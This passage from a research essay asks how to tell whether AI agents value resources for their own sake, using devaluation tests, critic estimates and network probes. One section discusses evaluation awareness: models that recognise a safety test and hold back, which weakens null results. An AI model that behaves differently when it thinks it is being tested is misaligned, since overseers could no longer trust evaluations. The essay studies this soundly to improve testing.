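The measure doesn't specifically test whether a resource loses its appeal when it leads nowhere. An experimenter could adapt it by giving both starting situations the same 50% chance of the good ending and adding a large budget to one of them. The model should then value the two equally, whatever values it gives the endings. If it values the endings at 1 and 0, both starting situations should be worth 0.5 to it. If it valued the one with the budget at 0.65, the extra 0.15 would have to come from something other than the endings. It might come from wanting money for its own sake, from uses for the money that the scenario doesn't mention, or from its training text, in which people nearly always prefer to have money. The model also gives nothing up by stating a preference, so its answers would need checking against what it does when it has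 to give something up.

### Agents that recognize a test

In the 1960s, the psychologist Martin Orne pointed out that people who notice what an experiment expects of them can produce it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most capable language models can also often recognize when someone is evaluating them, and offer a benchmark to measure this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and successive training stages of one family, Olmo. The internal signs of recognizing a test were already present when the model had only learned to predict text, and training on example responses made them stronger. A developer therefore can't prevent this *evaluation awareness* just by keeping tests out of the later training.

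A test with a useless resource may be especially easy to recognize. An offer to sell a password for a closed system is odd, and it becomes odder as the experimenter removes every possible use. Recognizing the test can change the result in either direction. A model that suspects a safety test may decline the password because that is what a well-behaved model would do. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may buy it, because puzzles rarely include useless items.

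Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews findings that models often behave more safely when they say they are being tested, and that adding such remarks to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changes how often it acts covertly. Knowledge about evaluations may make a model safer even if it never mentions them. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks have little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

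A null result, in which the agent leaves the useless resource alone, would be weaker evidence if even a moderate share of agents recognized the test and held back. Suppose one in five agents wants such resources, a test catches nine out of ten of those, and agents that don't want them always pass. An agent that passes then has about a 2% chance of wanting them. If half of the agents that want them recognize the test and hold back, the chance rises to 12%. Testers would also need more agents. If none of 100 separately trained agents shows the behaviour, up to 3% could still want such resources, but up to 6% could if half of those would hide it.

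A positive result is more convincing if awareness of being tested mainly makes models behave well, because the agent took the resource despite that awareness, but less convincing if the model mistook the test for a puzzle.

Checking what a model says isn't enough to rule out that it knows it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the replies and readable reasoning from their 1,680 runs and found 11 clear cases in which a model suspected a test, and in ten of them it didn't take the shortcut. They note that the search can't show how many models noticed without saying so, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that what models represent internally can differ from what they say. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test, and it measures this awareness but doesn't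 claim to remove it.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues works with any test that runs on Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models. *Instrumental Choices* ran on Inspect, so the benchmark could show whether models more often recognize that they are being tested when the shortcut is useless than when it is useful. If they do, some of the drop from 17 shortcuts to 1 may come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested.

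## What the results can show, and what reading the network adds

When an agent gives up points for a key it can't use, an experimenter may claim anything from "it took the key in this room" to "it wants keys". These claims differ mainly in how much they imply about untested situations.

### From one room to everywhere

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The agent gave something up for a useless key in this room | Repeated runs there, with an empty detour and a vase for comparison |
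| It does so across a stated range of rooms | Runs in a sample of rooms from that range, at several prices |
| Something in the agent gives keys worth whatever their use | Controls for the other explanations, and evidence from inside the network |
| It would pursue keys for their own sake anywhere | More rooms than anyone can test |

The claim about one room describes only what happened there, so repeated runs can settle it. The experiment in which a language model fetched a key on a grid without a door comes close to supporting it, but had no useless object for comparison.

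To make a claim about a range, the experimenter has to define the range and sample from it. The arithmetic is the same as for agents trained from different seeds. If the agent buys the useless key in all 30 rooms drawn at random from a long list, it might still refuse in up to a tenth of the listed rooms. If it buys the key in all 300 rooms of a larger sample, it might still refuse in up to 1%. Only testing every listed room can rule out refusals completely, and even then the result doesn't cover rooms that aren't on the list.

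A context-free want in the strictest sense would cover every situation, so a single clear refusal refutes it. If an agent takes a two-step detour for a useless key in a bare room but won't make the same detour in a room with red walls, its want depends on the walls. Finite tests can therefore refute the strictest claim but never prove it. Refuting it changes little in practice, because an agent that takes useless keys in 95% of rooms gives a developer nearly as much reason to worry as one that takes them in all. It is more useful to know the range of rooms in which the agent takes useless keys, and how long a detour it will make for them, than whether the want is perfectly general.

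### Belief and desire

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a rule they proposed in 1990 for deciding when an animal's action shows that it wants something. Under this rule, we should explain an action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it comes from rationally combining a belief that the action causes some outcome with a desire for that outcome.

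*Actions and Habits* (2018) explains how researchers test the two criteria. Devaluation tests the *desire criterion*. The *belief criterion* requires the effect of devaluation to depend on what the action produces. The rats that Adams and Dickinson trained met both, since devaluing the food they earned reduced their lever pressing more than devaluing the free food did. Habits fail at least one of the criteria.

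The result for an agent that collects useless keys depends on which outcome the experimenter has in mind. If the agent keeps fetching keys after the chests are gone, it fails the desire criterion for chests. It may still meet both criteria for keys, and an experimenter would have to show that it does before saying that the agent wants keys.

One way to do this is to penalize the agent for holding keys. Suppose the agent has learned that one lever drops a key that opens chests and another drops a card that opens gates. The experimenter removes all chests and gates, and the agent still gives something up to press both levers. The agent then goes into a separate room with no levers, where it loses a point for every step on which it holds a key. Afterwards the experimenter freezes the agent's weights and offers it the levers again.

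| Agent | After the chests are gone | After keys also become costly |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what a key is good for | Stops pressing for keys | Still doesn't press |
| Wants keys whatever their use | Keeps pressing | Presses less for keys, as much for cards |
| Presses out of value-free habit | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing both levers |
| Acts on an old stored value for pressing | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing both levers |

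A drop in pressing for keys alone would be good evidence, because it requires the agent to connect the lever with keys and use their current value. An agent that keeps pressing is harder to interpret. It could want keys and still act on the value it learned for the lever when keys were harmless.

Heyes and Dickinson warn that a failed test may mean only that the researcher changed the wrong thing. For example, Dickinson and Dawson found that rats adjust to a change from hunger to thirst only if they have already had the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. If a researcher made hungry rats thirsty without that experience and they worked for sugar water as before, the researcher might wrongly conclude that desire played no part.

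Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected to the 1990 rule because no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own, and a researcher can always save the hypothesis by changing a background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and defend their criteria as useful in practice, not as logically decisive. They worry more that people see desires in behaviour too readily. Even a sunflower turning towards the light invites such an explanation, so researchers have to say when they would reject it. Likewise, when an agent leaves a key alone, someone who believes that it wants keys can always say that the detour was too long or that the agent overlooked the key. The experimenter should decide before the test which refusals will count against that belief.

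Their reply also describes a pigeon that kept returning to a behaviour that lost it food. A small spot had always come before food, so the bird pecked at it. The researchers then withheld the food on every trial in which the bird pecked. The bird stopped pecking, the food returned, and that made the spot attractive again, so the bird went back to pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. A belief that pecking brings food can't explain this, because the bird resumed after getting food without pecking. An experimenter could set up the same conditions for an agent that is still learning, with a chest that opens only if the agent leaves a certain key on the floor. An agent that has learned what its actions lead to, and cares more about chests than keys, should settle on leaving the key. If the agent went back to the key after each success, that would suggest the key is attractive because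 of its association with chests.

Desire is hard to measure without also measuring belief. Bennett (1991) argues in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. In the corridor, an agent could make the same detour because it likes keys or because it suspects there is a chest.

The problem is worse with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both their beliefs and their goals, and that researchers disagree about which drives they have, if any. In a purely conversational setting, a model's only actions are what it writes. If it calls a password worthless in one reply and valuable in another, it isn't obvious which reply to count as its belief. A test in which the model has to give something up to get the password at least adds a choice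 to compare with the replies.

### Is a goal a pattern or something inside the agent?

Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal draws on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating something as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without further training. On this view, "wants keys whatever their use" summarises how the agent behaves across a range of rooms, and searching for a want inside the agent adds nothing to that summary.

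On the other view, the cause of the behaviour is a further fact, which can differ between two agents with identical records. Heyes and Dickinson take this view, arguing that evolution can make an animal's behaviour look rational in its natural surroundings whatever causes it, so researchers have to study the behaviour where the usual connections between actions and results no longer hold. Training can likewise make an agent's behaviour look rational whatever causes it.

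Langosco and colleagues' formal definition shows how far behaviour alone can go. From an observed path τ, they calculate how likely each possible reward function R is:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is how likely R seemed beforehand and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. Suppose that we think it equally likely that an agent values chests alone or also likes keys. Rooms with a chest leave the odds even, because both kinds of agent take the same path there. In a room without a chest, a path that has a probability of 0.9 for the agent that likes keys and 0.1 for the other raises the first possibility to 90%.

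Both views make the same predictions about the rooms the experimenter has tested, but they differ on what to expect next. An outdated value, a habit and a want can all produce the same behaviour while the weights are frozen, then different behaviour once learning resumes or the keys look different. The agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone could have been acting on any of the three, so the description "prefers shields to apples" doesn't tell us in which untested situations they would stop collecting them.

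A defender of the behavioural view can rightly reply that these differences are also behaviour, which more tests could reveal. But some of those tests would require situations that a developer doesn't want to create, such as giving an agent real administrator passwords. Knowing the cause of the behaviour would help to predict what the agent would do in those situations. The question matters less for likings that never affect an optimal agent's choices, because calling them likings doesn't change what the agent will do.

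### What a critic's estimates show

The critic seems an obvious place to look for how much an agent values something. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It earns a point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses a tenth of a point whenever its health rises or falls. After 10 billion steps of training, the researchers froze the network and recorded 10,000 runs. They then changed single features of the recorded situations and noted how the critic's estimate changed.

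Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent held one and was about to mine a diamond. They made three altered copies of each: one without the pickaxe, one with stone in place of every visible diamond, and one with both changes. The critic valued the original above all three copies in 3,330 situations (95.61%). In the same test with iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, it did so in 87.67% of situations.

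The critic therefore doesn't simply give a high value to any situation with a diamond in it. But the ordering doesn't measure what an unusable diamond is worth, as two imaginary critics show:

| Situation | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Diamond only | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both critics pass the test because the top row has the highest value. To find out what a diamond adds when the agent has no pickaxe, we have to compare having only the diamond with having neither item. The diamond adds 0.3 for critic A and nothing for critic B.

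Even a difference of 0.3 would not show that the critic values something useless, because the agent might make a pickaxe later. Naderi and colleagues left out 21 situations in which the agent had the materials for another pickaxe, but in the rest it could still gather them. The agent's discount factor is 0.99, so a diamond it can mine in 100 steps is worth 0.37 points now.

Crafter allows a stricter comparison. Only the first diamond earns a point and no tool requires one, so a second diamond is useless for the rest of the run. In situations where the agent already holds a diamond, an experimenter could compare the critic's estimates with another diamond in view and with stone in its place. Stone isn't quite neutral, because the agent can mine that too, but a large difference would mean that the critic assigns value to a useless diamond.

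Naderi and colleagues varied how much the agent needed water. In 9,473 situations, they compared the critic's estimate with water in view and with grass in its place, both for a very thirsty agent and for one that had drunk its fill. When the agent's health was low, water added more to the estimate for the thirsty agent than for the other in 98.47% of cases. The figure for cows and hunger was 99.82%. These comparisons are closer to an unusable-resource test than the one with diamonds, because the resource stays the same and only its use changes. But an agent that isn't thirsty now will be later, so water never becomes useless. The ordering also doesn't show how much the critic values water for an agent that has had enough.

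They also swapped the agent's inventories between a situation a fifth of the way through a run and one four fifths of the way through. In 89.1% of 10,000 such pairs, the later inventory, which is usually fuller, lowered the critic's estimate in both situations. The agent has no memory, and they conclude that its critic uses the inventory to estimate how many points are left to earn.

This doesn't mean that the agent would rather have less. Suppose the critic's estimate is 5.0 before the agent makes a pickaxe and 4.3 afterwards. Making the pickaxe earns a point, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 1 + 0.99 × 4.3 = 5.26. That is more than 5.0, so the agent should make it. The estimate for having an item is therefore not enough to show how much the agent likes it. Crafter also gives a point for the first unit of every material, which rewards collecting directly, and a test of unusable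 resources has to avoid this.

The recorded runs include something like an unplanned task-removal test. Staying alive helps with almost any achievement, but once few achievements are left, it mostly exposes the agent to losses of health. Losing a health point on step 10 and regaining it on step 30 lowers the discounted return by about 0.017 points. Walking into lava ends the run without a penalty, and 69.0% of the runs ended that way, including 78.0% of those in which the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% of the others. Just before the agent walked into lava, the critic's estimate was negative in about 72% of cases.

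Naderi and colleagues interpret this as the agent ending runs that offered no further reward. If so, training had not made it want to stay alive regardless of reward. But some of these deaths could be accidents, and estimates late in a run are close to zero, so many are likely to be negative anyway. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, the behaviour disappeared. That fits their interpretation, but the penalty also gave the agent a reason to be more careful around lava. All these results come from agents trained with a single random seed.

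### When the actor and the critic disagree

A critic's estimate is not the same as what the agent wants, because the actor chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues found a clear example in CoinRun, a game where the coin was always beside a wall at the right end of the level during training.

The critic had learned to value reaching the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In a calculation of which parts of the image most affected the estimate, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

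The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. It kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right. Both stand-ins led to the coin in training, so the actor and critic did not have to learn the same one.

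A mismatch between the actor and critic over a useless key could mislead an experimenter. The critic might correctly give the key no value while the actor fetches it anyway, or it might overvalue a key that the actor ignores. During a test with frozen weights, the critic has no part in the choice. When learning resumes, its estimates are used to compute the temporal-difference error. In CoinRun, stepping past the wall would then give a negative error, and training would discourage the actor from doing it until the critic's estimates changed. So a critic is a better guide to how more training will change an agent's behavior than to what the agent will do now.

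This also limits the Crafter results, which concern only the critic. We would learn more if the experimenter also gave the actor the same altered situations. When the agent faces a diamond but has no pickaxe, we could compare how often it tries to mine the diamond with how often it tries something else that can't work.

### Changing what is inside

An experimenter can also look for an agent's beliefs inside its network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did this with *probes*, small networks that learn to predict facts from another network's internal activity. The researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activity. The best type of probe was correct about 70% of the time, and on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their real positions.

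They then checked the agent's moves against the map that the probe had recovered, and about 82.5% were right on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid, not from pursuing something else. Some of those matches must be luck, because a random move on an open grid is right for about half of all possible goals. About 87% of the agent's moves were right on the real grid, slightly more than on the recovered map. The probe therefore gives only a rough picture of what guides the agent, and it recovers where things are but not what they are worth.

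A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To check whether the model used what the probes found, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. In these preliminary tests, the model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the model gives its move. Replacing the activity in a single layer at the places where the probes read had no effect.

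Intervening on the network could let an experimenter move from a pattern of choices to the claim that something in the agent gives keys value regardless of their use. Suppose the experimenter finds a signal in a maze agent that is strong whenever a key is in view, with or without a chest. The signal may only indicate that a key is present. To test whether it represents the key's value, the experimenter can turn it down and measure the longest detour the agent accepts. In the corridor without a chest, an agent that values keys at 0.4 accepts up to 6 extra steps. If the signal represents that value, halving the signal should cut the limit to 2, and adding it when only a vase is in view should make the agent take detours for the vase.

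The same method could show whether the agent likes keys or fetches them in case it finds a chest. If it fetches the key as insurance, weakening the signal for an expected chest should stop it from doing so. If it likes keys, that change should make little difference. Either result needs a comparison with an equally large change to an unrelated signal, because an agent may also stop fetching keys when the experimenter has damaged its network. After the change to the chest signal, the agent should still find the exit and open chests with a key it already holds. These experiments depend on finding signals separate enough to change one at a time, and Schulz and Scheuber expect the same obstacle to silencing a habit pathway in a language model.

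If no chain of connections in the network led from the part of the input that shows chests to the signal for a key's worth, chests couldn't affect that signal in any maze, including those nobody has tried. No number of test mazes could establish that. But almost every unit in a network usually has some influence on almost every later one, so an experimenter could show only that chests barely affected the signal in the mazes tested.
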